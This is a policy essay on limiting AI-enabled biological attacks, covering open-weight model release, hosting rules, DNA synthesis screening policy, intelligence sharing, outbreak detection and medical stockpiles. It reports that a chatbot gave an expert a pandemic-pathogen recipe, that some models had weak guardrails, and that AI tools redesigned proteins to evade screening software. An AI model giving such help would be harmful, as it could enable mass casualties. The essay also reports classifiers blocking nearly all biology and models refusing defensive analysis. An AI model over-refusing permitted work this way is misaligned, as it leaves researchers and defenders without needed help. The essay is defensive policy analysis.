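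Marshall and colleagues recommend removing a narrow set of the most dangerous topics from training data and reserving a wider set of dual-use topics for verified scientists. The second recommendation can't work for a published model, because everyone gets the same knowledge from it. A developer could, however, publish a filtered version and keep an unfiltered one on its own servers for vetted laboratories. Reflection hasn't done this. It reports filtering out personal data and sexual content, and says it will add filters aimed at individual harms later.

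A developer can also release a model in stages, offering it through its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was well behind the leading closed models at hacking. The assessment did not cover biology, but two governments had been able to examine a Chinese model before the planned release of its weights. A gap of two or three months between the two steps would leave time for proper biological tests, including tests of a version with its refusals removed.

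If those tests show that a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the only reliable safeguard left is to withhold its weights. Closed developers do this routinely, but it is a larger sacrifice for a company whose customers chose it because they can run and adapt its models themselves.

### Hosting and cloud firms

Some open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters and would need roughly 500 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Many users therefore use open models through companies that host them. According to Ticong, DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models.

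Companies that host open-weight models can run classifiers, check customers and report suspicious use, much as closed developers do. Governments could require this of every host in their territory, wherever the model came from. A model-sharing site such as Hugging Face could also refuse to distribute a model that failed a test for biological risk, which would make the model harder to find but wouldn't erase existing copies.

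An attacker can avoid these checks by renting bare computing power, since the cloud firm may then know who the customer is but not what they ask the model. A smaller model can run without rented hardware. Qwen3.8 27B needs about 27 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, so it can run on a powerful desktop computer. In BioStudyBench it passed 56% of tasks with data and tools, well below the best models. Rules for hosts would therefore keep the strongest open models from casual attackers, but that protection will shrink as small models improve.

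### What one government can do about another country's models

In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, Adler (2025), who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, worries most about a capable model that is free to download and made outside American jurisdiction. When Anthropic tested DeepSeek's model in early 2025, it found few if any guardrails on sensitive biological tasks, though the model wasn't yet very capable. Adler wants the United States to require testing, but argues that it also needs agreements with other major powers, including China.

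A government acting alone has fairly weak tools for controlling open-weight and foreign models. Restrictions on selling advanced chips may delay a foreign developer, but they can't single out dangerous biological models from harmless ones, and they do nothing about weights already online. American export rules generally exempt published information, so the power used to shut off Fable in June doesn't easily extend to a model that anyone can download. A government can refuse to buy products built on unsafe models, which would put commercial pressure on their developers but wouldn't affect an attacker who downloads a free copy.

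China has more direct authority over its own developers. Its 2021 Biosecurity Law covers dangerous pathogens, laboratories and biotechnology research, and its 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures exempt developers that don't offer such a service, so they are better suited to regulating a domestic chatbot than model weights downloaded abroad. A non-binding framework from September 2025 lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk of AI. China could build on it by requiring companies to test models for biological risks before publishing their weights.

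American and Chinese experts have found some common ground. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, from a Chinese arms control association (CACDA) and an American non-profit (NTI), calls for continued dialogue and for frameworks against mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. NTI says cooperation is increasingly essential because non-state actors might misuse biology by accident or on purpose. In April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement on biological misuse. Neither statement binds governments or companies, but both give officials a starting point.

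An agreement on published weights could be easier to monitor than many arms control treaties, because a company can't publish a model in secret the way a state can hide a weapons laboratory. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on its own servers. But a breach found after publication can't be reversed, so an agreement would need to require testing before publication. It could begin with few participants, since four Chinese companies made eight of the 13 models in Reflection's comparison.

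### The case for keeping models open

Defenders of open models argue that restrictions would also do harm. Researchers can examine and alter a published model in ways that developers of closed models don't allow, and AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. Hospitals and companies can run a published model without sending data to its developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw it. Open models can also cost less. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models always solved.

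Openness can help defenders too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how commercial models refused to analyse material from a live cyberattack on Hugging Face, and the company then used its own copy of GLM-5.2. The paper argues that the value of a restriction depends on how long it delays skilled attackers and how long it delays defenders, and finds that current evidence doesn't establish either. If attackers can quickly find a substitute while defenders have to wait for permission, withholding a model may make everyone less safe.

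The argument is weaker for biology. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it, whereas a vaccine must be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. Restrictions may also delay a novice, who depends heavily on the model, much longer than a skilled attacker. But when Fable blocked almost all biology, vaccine researchers faced the same problem as Hugging Face, and an open model was one way around it. Together, these points favour restricting only models that fail a biological test over a general ban on publishing weights.

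Open models therefore strengthen the case for governments to lead, but only on some of the work. A law can make a less careful developer keep its weights private, which other developers can't do. But an American law would stop only American companies, including those whose open models refuse dangerous requests most often. If their customers moved to more permissive Chinese models, the law could make casual misuse easier. It would need a matching Chinese rule to achieve much.

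Private organisations can spread a standard across borders without a treaty. SecureBio created BioTIER with money from foundations and several AI firms, and Reflection used it to test both Chinese and American models. Any developer could run the same test before publishing a model, and could filter its training data without waiting for a law. However, SecureBio can't stop a company from publishing a model that fails the test.

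Even a perfect agreement would come too late for models already online. Governments can still require hosts to add safeguards, but to stop an attacker running a private copy, they have to rely on controls that work regardless of the model, such as screening DNA orders.

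## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who runs a private copy of an AI model may still have to order synthetic DNA, and the supplier can refuse to make it. Some suppliers began checking orders in the early 2000s, before any government asked them to. The US government did not back screening with independent verification and serious penalties until November 2026. Within biology, this history is the clearest evidence of what companies will do voluntarily and what requires government action.

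### How a supplier checks an order

Screening begins with software that compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Because DNA carries instructions for making proteins, the software also works out which proteins the order could produce and compares those. Harmless relatives of a dangerous organism may share many of its genes, so a match doesn't always indicate danger. In its 2010 guidance, the US government therefore told suppliers to follow up when an order resembled a regulated organism more closely than any other.

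The supplier also confirms the customer's identity and institution and checks the name against government lists of prohibited buyers. If the order contains a sequence of concern, meaning one that could help an organism cause disease or produce a toxin, the supplier asks what the research is for. A human expert then accepts the order, asks for more information or rejects it. A supplier that can't resolve its doubts is supposed to contact the FBI.

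Finally, the supplier keeps a record so that investigators can trace an order that nobody thought suspicious at the time. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that the 2010 guidance asked for eight years of records because prosecutors have that long to charge someone with possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

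Checking customers now accounts for most of the cost of screening, because free software can check the sequences. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

### Suppliers moved first

In 2002, scientists in New York State showed they could make infectious poliovirus without using any natural virus. Around the same time, a supplier called Blue Heron agreed to try screening software. In June 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. That summer, Blue Heron and six other suppliers formed a consortium to agree on common precautions.

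The prospect of regulation also helped prompt suppliers to start screening voluntarily. A 2004 law had made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime carrying at least 25 years in prison, in wording that arguably also covered the virus used in the vaccine. Suppliers feared that they could accidentally help commit a serious felony, and they wanted a say in whatever Congress did next.

In 2009 the industry argued over how thoroughly to check orders. An association started by German suppliers wanted human experts to examine worrying matches. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed comparing orders automatically with a preselected list, which would have been faster and cheaper. Critics said this was weaker than what many suppliers already did, and the two companies had dropped the proposal by September. On November 19 they joined three others in founding the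 International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review. Pressure from within the industry and from outside critics had maintained the standard without a regulator.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance eight days later. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, followed in October 2010 after 22 responses from the public. Compliance was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants. Officials had chosen guidelines partly because they would be easier to update than a law. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, made the same argument, calling regulations slow to develop and hard to modify.

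HHS was also slow to update its guidelines. It began a review in 2018, let it lapse, restarted it in 2020 and published the revision in October 2023, 13 years after the original. The IGSC revised its protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024. The 2023 HHS guidance extended screening to RNA, much shorter sequences, and dangerous sequences from organisms that the government doesn't regulate. It also covered the makers of machines that synthesise DNA.

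In December 2006, government advisers recommended that federal research money go only to those who buy from suppliers that screen orders. The White House adopted the idea in a 2024 framework, which was due to bind federally funded researchers from April 26, 2025. Suppliers would vouch for their own compliance. President Biden had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop screening standards and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests, but neither agency had finished when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

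On May 5, nine days after the framework's start date, Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies until August to revise or replace the framework and until November to plan how to cover buyers who don't receive federal money. The government missed both deadlines. ASPR's official web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said an update would follow once the replacement was ready.

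Researchers disagreed about whether the 2023 guidance still applied. In October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) was still warning suppliers about a stage of the 2024 framework due on October 13, although Epstein and colleagues consider that framework rescinded. Companies that had asked for clear rules did not know for 18 months which ones were in force.

### How well voluntary screening worked

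By one estimate, IGSC members handle about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both claims can be true, because a few large companies make most of the DNA and some small ones may screen without saying so. The 80% figure is a good measure of how many honest customers go through screening, but a much weaker measure of whether an attacker would, because an attacker can choose a small supplier as easily as a large one.

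In the best-known test of this screening, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had FBI approval to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. The person placing the orders used a pseudonym and had no ties to influenza research. Esvelt (2024) told the Senate that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA, together enough to make the virus three times over. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC.

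The IGSC called the study misleading, saying its members had screened the orders correctly and knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories. This is a fair objection to any claim that the same suppliers would have served a complete stranger. It is less reassuring about a trained attacker with a respectable employer, and it doesn't solve the problem that one supplier can't see what the others have sold.

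Other evidence suggests that screening is patchy. IFP says that unpublished tests, designed with help from industry and government, have confirmed that screening is inadequate against a determined buyer. IFP also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to a co-working space without being asked any questions. Because the full test results are secret, outsiders can't tell how often suppliers fail or whether they have improved. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes tests planned for 2024 and 2025 that suppliers would help design, using customers and sequences of varying risk. The industry would find such tests harder to dismiss.

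In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, several DNA suppliers and other organisations reported that AI tools could redesign proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. They helped develop a software patch, after which the screening missed 3% of the dangerous sequences. The tests took place entirely on computers. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and that screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared.

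In this strong example of voluntary action, companies found a weakness and developed a patch for it within one project, while the government missed the deadline for its own policy. But the patch protects only the suppliers that install it, and nobody had the authority to make the others install it.

### Why suppliers asked for a law

Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls the current arrangement largely an honour system. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he says that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, and a supplier that skips it may win the order instead.

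Suppose a new customer places a $100 order on which the supplier would make $10. A human check at $14.04 would cost more than the whole profit, while a check at $1.18 would cost about an eighth of it. Cheaper tools therefore reduce the pressure to skip screening but don't remove it, because a supplier that checks customers is still at a disadvantage against a competitor that checks nobody.

The supplier that pays for the check also gets little of the benefit. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and if someone did, investigators might struggle to trace the DNA to the company that made it. IFP concludes that some companies will not screen unless they have to. A supplier that already screens could support a legal requirement out of self-interest as well as concern for safety, because its competitors would have to bear the cost too.

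On June 3, 2026, suppliers, scientists and the heads of rival AI companies asked Congress in an open letter to make both screening and record keeping compulsory (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). The suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed. IFP organised the letter with the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons*, 2026).

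The AI executives were asking Congress to regulate another industry, since the burden of screening falls mostly on DNA suppliers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out. The suppliers' signatures are therefore more persuasive, though large suppliers also have a stake in regulation because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that established suppliers could shape the rules to their own advantage. They suggest that public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services would help small suppliers keep up.

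### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued its replacement policy, NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the executive order's deadline. It takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027, almost 21 years after the government's advisers proposed a funding condition. The table compares it with its predecessors.

| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
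|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence to check | 200 nucleotides | 50 | 50, from 2026 | 50 |
| Benchtop machines | Not covered | Suppliers should vet buyers and track use | Suppliers must vet buyers | Machine must refuse unauthorised jobs |
| Who must comply | Nobody | Nobody | Federally funded buyers | Federally funded buyers |
| Who vouches for the supplier | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier | NIST verifies the screening and tests suppliers |
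| Minimum time to keep records | 8 years | 3 years | 3 years | 8 years |

Under NSTM-6, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use a NIST-verified screener to check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The same goes for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

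NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the policy's penalties. A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and a ban on new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test whether screeners and suppliers catch dangerous orders.

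This divides the responsibility sensibly. Suppliers do the screening, a public body sets the standard and checks compliance, and the buyer's institution has a strong reason to enforce the standard. But NIST's duties depend on funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*). A future president could also withdraw the policy, as Trump did with the previous one.

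The largest gap is that NSTM-6 doesn't cover buyers without federal money. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that 75% of American life sciences research is federally funded, but the policy may cover a smaller share of DNA orders, because drug companies are among the main buyers. A terrorist is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy stops them only if their supplier screens private customers too. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to start screening.

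Experts quoted by 王 raised other problems. Esvelt thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, and laboratories already have many older machines. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins.

### How many suppliers have to screen

Gammack writes that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work, which would make screening only as effective as its weakest supplier. IFP disagrees, arguing that screening by most suppliers is enough if attackers can't tell which ones screen, because any order could then lead to an investigation. It compares this to a hidden radio transmitter that American police used to track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars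 were equipped.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of suppliers screen orders and each of those catches 90% of dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being flagged. If only 20% of suppliers screened, the chance would be 18%. In either case, an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from one of them with no risk of being flagged.

How well screening works depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm leads the police to the attacker, 72% of attackers fail at their first order. If suppliers only refuse the order and tell nobody, an attacker willing to try three suppliers fails 37% of the time when 80% of suppliers screen, and less than 1% of the time when 20% do. Similarly, in IFP's own model, which also allows for repeated attempts, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly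 above 50% or 60%. IFP's target is for 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030.

This makes partial coverage more useful than the weakest-link view suggests, but it is a poor argument for relying on voluntary screening, which too few suppliers have adopted. It also counts against a rule tied to research funding. Scientists with grants would have to know which suppliers are certified, and a list of these would also help an attacker identify the rest. A law that applied to every supplier would not require such a list.

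### Bills in Congress and laws abroad

Two bills would extend screening to buyers without federal money. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains that the bill would cover every company selling synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, to American customers, and would set up audits and adversarial tests. The Commerce Department would list the sequences of concern, with special attention to those that could create a pathogen with pandemic potential. Clearly harmless products would be exempt.

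H.R. 10197 has been with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce since August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Its stated purpose is to make DNA synthesis more secure in interstate and foreign commerce. It appears to be the House bill from August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's. The Senate bill also orders a review of the government's biosecurity powers as a whole, which makes it more ambitious but gives opponents more to object to.

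NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants Congress to merge them. Its preferred law would also cover resellers and foreign customers, and would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules. Both bills will expire if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, so NTI is aiming for a merged bill early in the next one. If that bill became law in March 2027 and the department met its deadline, the rules would be ready by March 2028. Few American agencies write rules that fast, though the department could reuse the standards NIST is preparing for NSTM-6.

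The California and New York legislatures have considered similar bills. Gammack credits California for acting but thinks rules that differ by state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. Other countries have made no more progress than the United States, as the next table shows.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Who would have to screen | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Published |
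| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Under negotiation; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, under rules that a regulator would write | Stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms |

The EU's proposal is the strongest of the three. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and Mehta and Hopkins report that penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Britain has said that compulsory screening is a priority. A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that compulsory screening would bring British society £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. Those figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year. The benefits are much less certain than the cost, because they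 depend on how likely a pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one.

China has about a third of the world's suppliers and no national screening policy, though large companies such as BGI belong to the IGSC. American rules can influence some foreign suppliers. The United States buys roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think that requirements for selling there could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Suppliers that sell nothing to Americans would not have this incentive.

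### Control at the physical step

David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, is among those who think that control belongs at the step where a design becomes physical material, not in the AI model. Baker signed the June letter, but signing it doesn't commit anyone to that view. Altman and Amodei, whose companies run safeguards on their own models, also signed it.

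A genetic sequence can't infect anyone while it exists only as data. IFP and its partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. A DNA order also identifies the customer and the sequence they want, whereas an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, far fewer than the number of people who can download an AI model.

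Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model the attacker used, and it interferes less with research than restricting AI models does. Scientists can use any design tool freely and have to answer questions only when an order contains something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's classifier blocked almost all biology when Fable 5 launched. ChinaTalk adds that the United States and China could realistically negotiate over screening, because neither has strong reasons to oppose it.

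This argument is strong for biological design tools, because nobody monitors how people use most of them. It is weaker for chatbots that run on a developer's own servers. A user may tell a chatbot what they intend to do long before they order anything, or ask for help with laboratory work that involves no order. If developers removed their safeguards because suppliers screen orders, they would lose that early warning and save only a few per cent of their running costs.

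The physical step is also less secure than it looks. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. They can also get genetic material from repositories and from each other, and specialists consulted for *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* generally supported customer checks for these transfers too, at least for the most dangerous viruses. Some critics call screening requirements largely performative because universities already supervise the laboratories where scientists use synthetic DNA. University supervision may cover most customers, but it doesn't cover buyers with no university affiliation.

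AI is the most serious difficulty for screening. Screening software mostly detects sequences that resemble known threats, and AI design tools are getting better at producing sequences that resemble nothing in nature. As these tools improve, suppliers will learn less from reading an order. NIST is working on standards for judging sequences by what they can do instead of what they look like, but nobody can yet predict this reliably for every new design. The people who build the design tools are well placed to help, as Microsoft's researchers did, so controlling DNA synthesis will still depend partly on AI developers.

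Some of screening's main supporters are unsure how well it will keep working. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on DNA security, welcomed NSTM-6. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new laboratory techniques, and that many current screening methods may need further patches to cope with AI agents. They expect better software and policies to deal with both problems. They also accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case the foundation would give it lower priority. This warning deserves weight because a funder has reason to defend its past choices.

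IFP presents screening as a way to gain time while vaccines and protective equipment improve. On that view, the fact that screening may become less effective is a reason to act quickly, but IFP counted fewer than 50 people in the world working full-time on the security of synthetic DNA, and none on benchtop machines. Sentinel Bio is now recruiting for that work and starting a programme on other physical controls, including controls on contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. It also wants to develop better ways to report signs of misuse to the police, who can investigate customers whom suppliers have turned away.

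## Intelligence, outbreak detection and medical defence

When neither the AI model nor the DNA supplier stops an attacker, the police and intelligence services have the next chance. If they fail too, the death toll depends on how soon somebody notices the outbreak and how well people can protect themselves until a vaccine or drug is ready.

### What governments know and what companies know

Intelligence services hold classified information about who wants biological weapons, and the police can get a warrant to search a house or laboratory. But neither routinely sees what people ask a chatbot or order from a DNA supplier. The companies have those records but can't investigate the people behind them.

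The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense uses cybersecurity as its model for sharing this information, because governments and companies in that field already exchange warnings about threats. Officials could tell developers what to watch for without revealing how they know. Some information has reached officials less formally. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to an office building beside the White House in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and he told officials that a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration was powerful, but a government can't rely on individual experts to bring it such warnings.

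RAND (2026) published a strategy in August that would create more permanent channels. Three of its nine measures restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, one extends the screening of products and customers, and three deter attackers through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks. The other two are monitoring the use of AI models in real time and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

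To see why sharing helps, suppose a country has a million biologists, ten of whom are planning an attack. An AI developer and a DNA supplier each have an alarm that goes off for half of the attackers and one in a thousand of the other biologists. Each alarm alone flags five attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. If the alarms are independent, both go off for two or three attackers and about one innocent person.

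In practice, the two alarms are correlated, because a virologist who asks about dangerous viruses is also likely to order their DNA. If a fifth of the innocent people who set off the first alarm also set off the second, the police would have about 200 innocent scientists to check instead of 1,000. That is more manageable, but it still means investigating many people for doing their normal work.

A government could also misuse a database that links people's chatbot questions to their purchases. To reduce that risk, companies could submit flags under coded identities, and the police could learn a name only after two flags matched and a court agreed. This would need new legal rules. RAND says its strategy requires legal clarification, among other things, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

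Company records would reveal much less about a state weapons programme. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity work at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told 80,000 Hours that the US State Department believes Russia and North Korea have active programmes. He described a Soviet institute where most scientists thought they were helping to prevent plague, while an inner circle used their results to make weapons. An AI developer reading those scientists' questions would have seen ordinary plague research, so finding the inner circle is a job for spies and informants.

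After an attack, investigators would need to identify who was responsible. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that attackers are widely expected to use biological agents covertly, which makes timely detection and attribution central to deterrence. It says the necessary technologies are now largely available, but nobody has combined them into one system. The Bipartisan Commission wants investment in reference databases, methods for tracing a pathogen to its laboratory of origin, and marks that would identify AI-generated sequences. Britain already has a forensic laboratory network for this purpose, according to the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026).

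Attribution deters only attackers who fear the consequences of being identified. A government has territory, trade and its own survival to lose, so attribution is more likely to deter a government than to deter a cult that wants the world to end.

### Detecting outbreaks

Snyder-Beattie's plan for responding to a pathogen that is already spreading relies on protective equipment, protected buildings, detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The first three mostly provide time to develop the fourth. He thinks a crash programme could put most of this in place in about two and a half years, although the most ambitious drug research would take longer. He wants to start early because AI could speed up the design of pathogens much more than the manufacture of masks and filters.

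Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients arrive with symptoms that standard tests can't explain. A public health laboratory then sequences the genetic material in a sample. This can work quickly, and scientists in Wuhan sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster of cases. But early in the pandemic, clinics in Seattle assumed patients had flu and sent them home. The method works worst for a disease that spreads for years without symptoms, as HIV did.

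Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Coefficient Giving funds, uses it on wastewater from more than 20 American sites and has tried swabbing people in Boston's subway. In one Missouri city, it found influenza C, which doctors seldom test for, at about the same level as influenza A. Aircraft waste is especially useful because cold and detergent preserve it.

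The project's main weakness is sensitivity. Snyder-Beattie expected it to be able to detect a pathogen by the time it had infected 1% of a population, or about 3.4 million people in the United States. Detecting it at 0.1% would take roughly ten times as much sequencing. If infections double every three days, the extra sequencing would give about ten more days of warning.

Detecting an outbreak ten days earlier could be worth a lot, because the response could start sooner. If the United States spent half its output fighting a catastrophe, as some countries did in the Second World War, it would spend about $40 billion a day. But Snyder-Beattie doesn't expect metagenomic sequencing to contain an outbreak. He thinks traditional methods, such as testing hospital patients, are better for that, and that sequencing is most valuable against diseases with a long silent period.

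A company would struggle to sell outbreak warnings, because they are a public good and in most years there is nothing to warn about, so foundations and governments pay for them. In October 2026 Britain announced £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute had urged ministers to fund wastewater monitoring at airports. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says outbreak detection in the United States "remains too reactive".

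A national sequencing system has to run every year, including at sites that have never detected anything, and officials have to be ready to close schools or borders when it finds something. A foundation can show that sequencing works at 20 sites, but only a government can promise both to keep a national system running and to act on what it finds.

### Respirators and cleaner air

Snyder-Beattie's most concrete proposal is to stockpile elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. Each mask blocks around 99% of particles and lasts about 20 years in storage, and its filters last about six months in use. The model he favours also filters exhaled air, so when two people wear one, only about one particle in 10,000 passes between them.

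Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that mass production could bring the unit price down from the roughly $50 his interviewer paid to $10, and he hopes for $5. The table shows how much the cost of a stockpile depends on the unit price.

| People covered | At $5 each | At $10 each | At $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million essential workers | $150 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| All 340 million Americans | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $17 billion |
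| Everyone on Earth, with spares (10 billion masks) | $50 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |

These figures leave out storage, delivery and spare filters. At $10 each, masks for every American would cost about $170 million a year over their 20-year life, less than 2% of the roughly $10 billion a year that Snyder-Beattie says the country spends on missile defence.

The market provides too few respirators because hardly anyone buys one in a normal year, and then everyone wants one in the same week. A manufacturer that kept enough spare machines to meet that demand would lose money until it came. Buyers also have no reason to pay extra for the protection their respirators give other people.

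The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a US agency that helps companies develop medical defences, funded the research behind the respirator model Snyder-Beattie prefers. The Defense Department has ordered some respirators so far, but he knew of no other large orders. American states could also build stockpiles, an idea he discussed on The Frontier's *Pox Populi with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Charlie Petty, and Josh Wentzel*.

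The masks fit about 90% of faces without training, but a beard can break the seal. Health workers dislike them because they look frightening and make it harder to talk. Snyder-Beattie admitted that he had never worn one for a full working week, and that much of his plan had not yet been tested in practice. Having a few thousand volunteers wear the masks through ordinary shifts would be a cheap way to test them before anyone buys 30 million.

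People also need somewhere safe to take the masks off. One option is to fill rooms with an invisible vapour of propylene glycol or triethylene glycol, chemicals that damage and dry out microbes. In studies in military barracks in the 1940s, the vapour cut airborne pathogens by a factor of up to 10,000, but Snyder-Beattie expects only about a thirtyfold reduction in an ordinary building, because fresh air keeps carrying the vapour away. He considers the vapour very safe but wants more research on long-term exposure. High-grade air filters are another option, and about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through them. Ultraviolet lamps may help eventually, but he doubts that anyone could install them everywhere within two years.

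A landlord who installs better filters pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to visitors and the people they would otherwise have infected. Tenants can't see whether the air is clean, so the landlord can't easily charge more for it. Some of the missing research would cost very little. Snyder-Beattie said that nobody was working full-time on how to protect homes with materials already at hand, so a single salary would make a difference. Permanently upgrading schools and hospitals would cost far more, and only governments can write building codes.

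### Vaccines and drugs

A company that prepares a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet has only one likely customer, a government. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for over $1 billion. Snyder-Beattie estimates that this was at least a thousand times what an attack with a similar virus would cost to carry out. At that ratio, no government can afford to stockpile vaccines against every pathogen an attacker might choose.

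Scientists would therefore have to develop most vaccines after an outbreak began. COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and an international effort aims to reduce that to 100 days. But the omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks, so even a vaccine developed in 100 days would have arrived eight weeks after that wave. An attacker might also design a pathogen to resist vaccines, and Snyder-Beattie says few people are working on new antiviral drugs.

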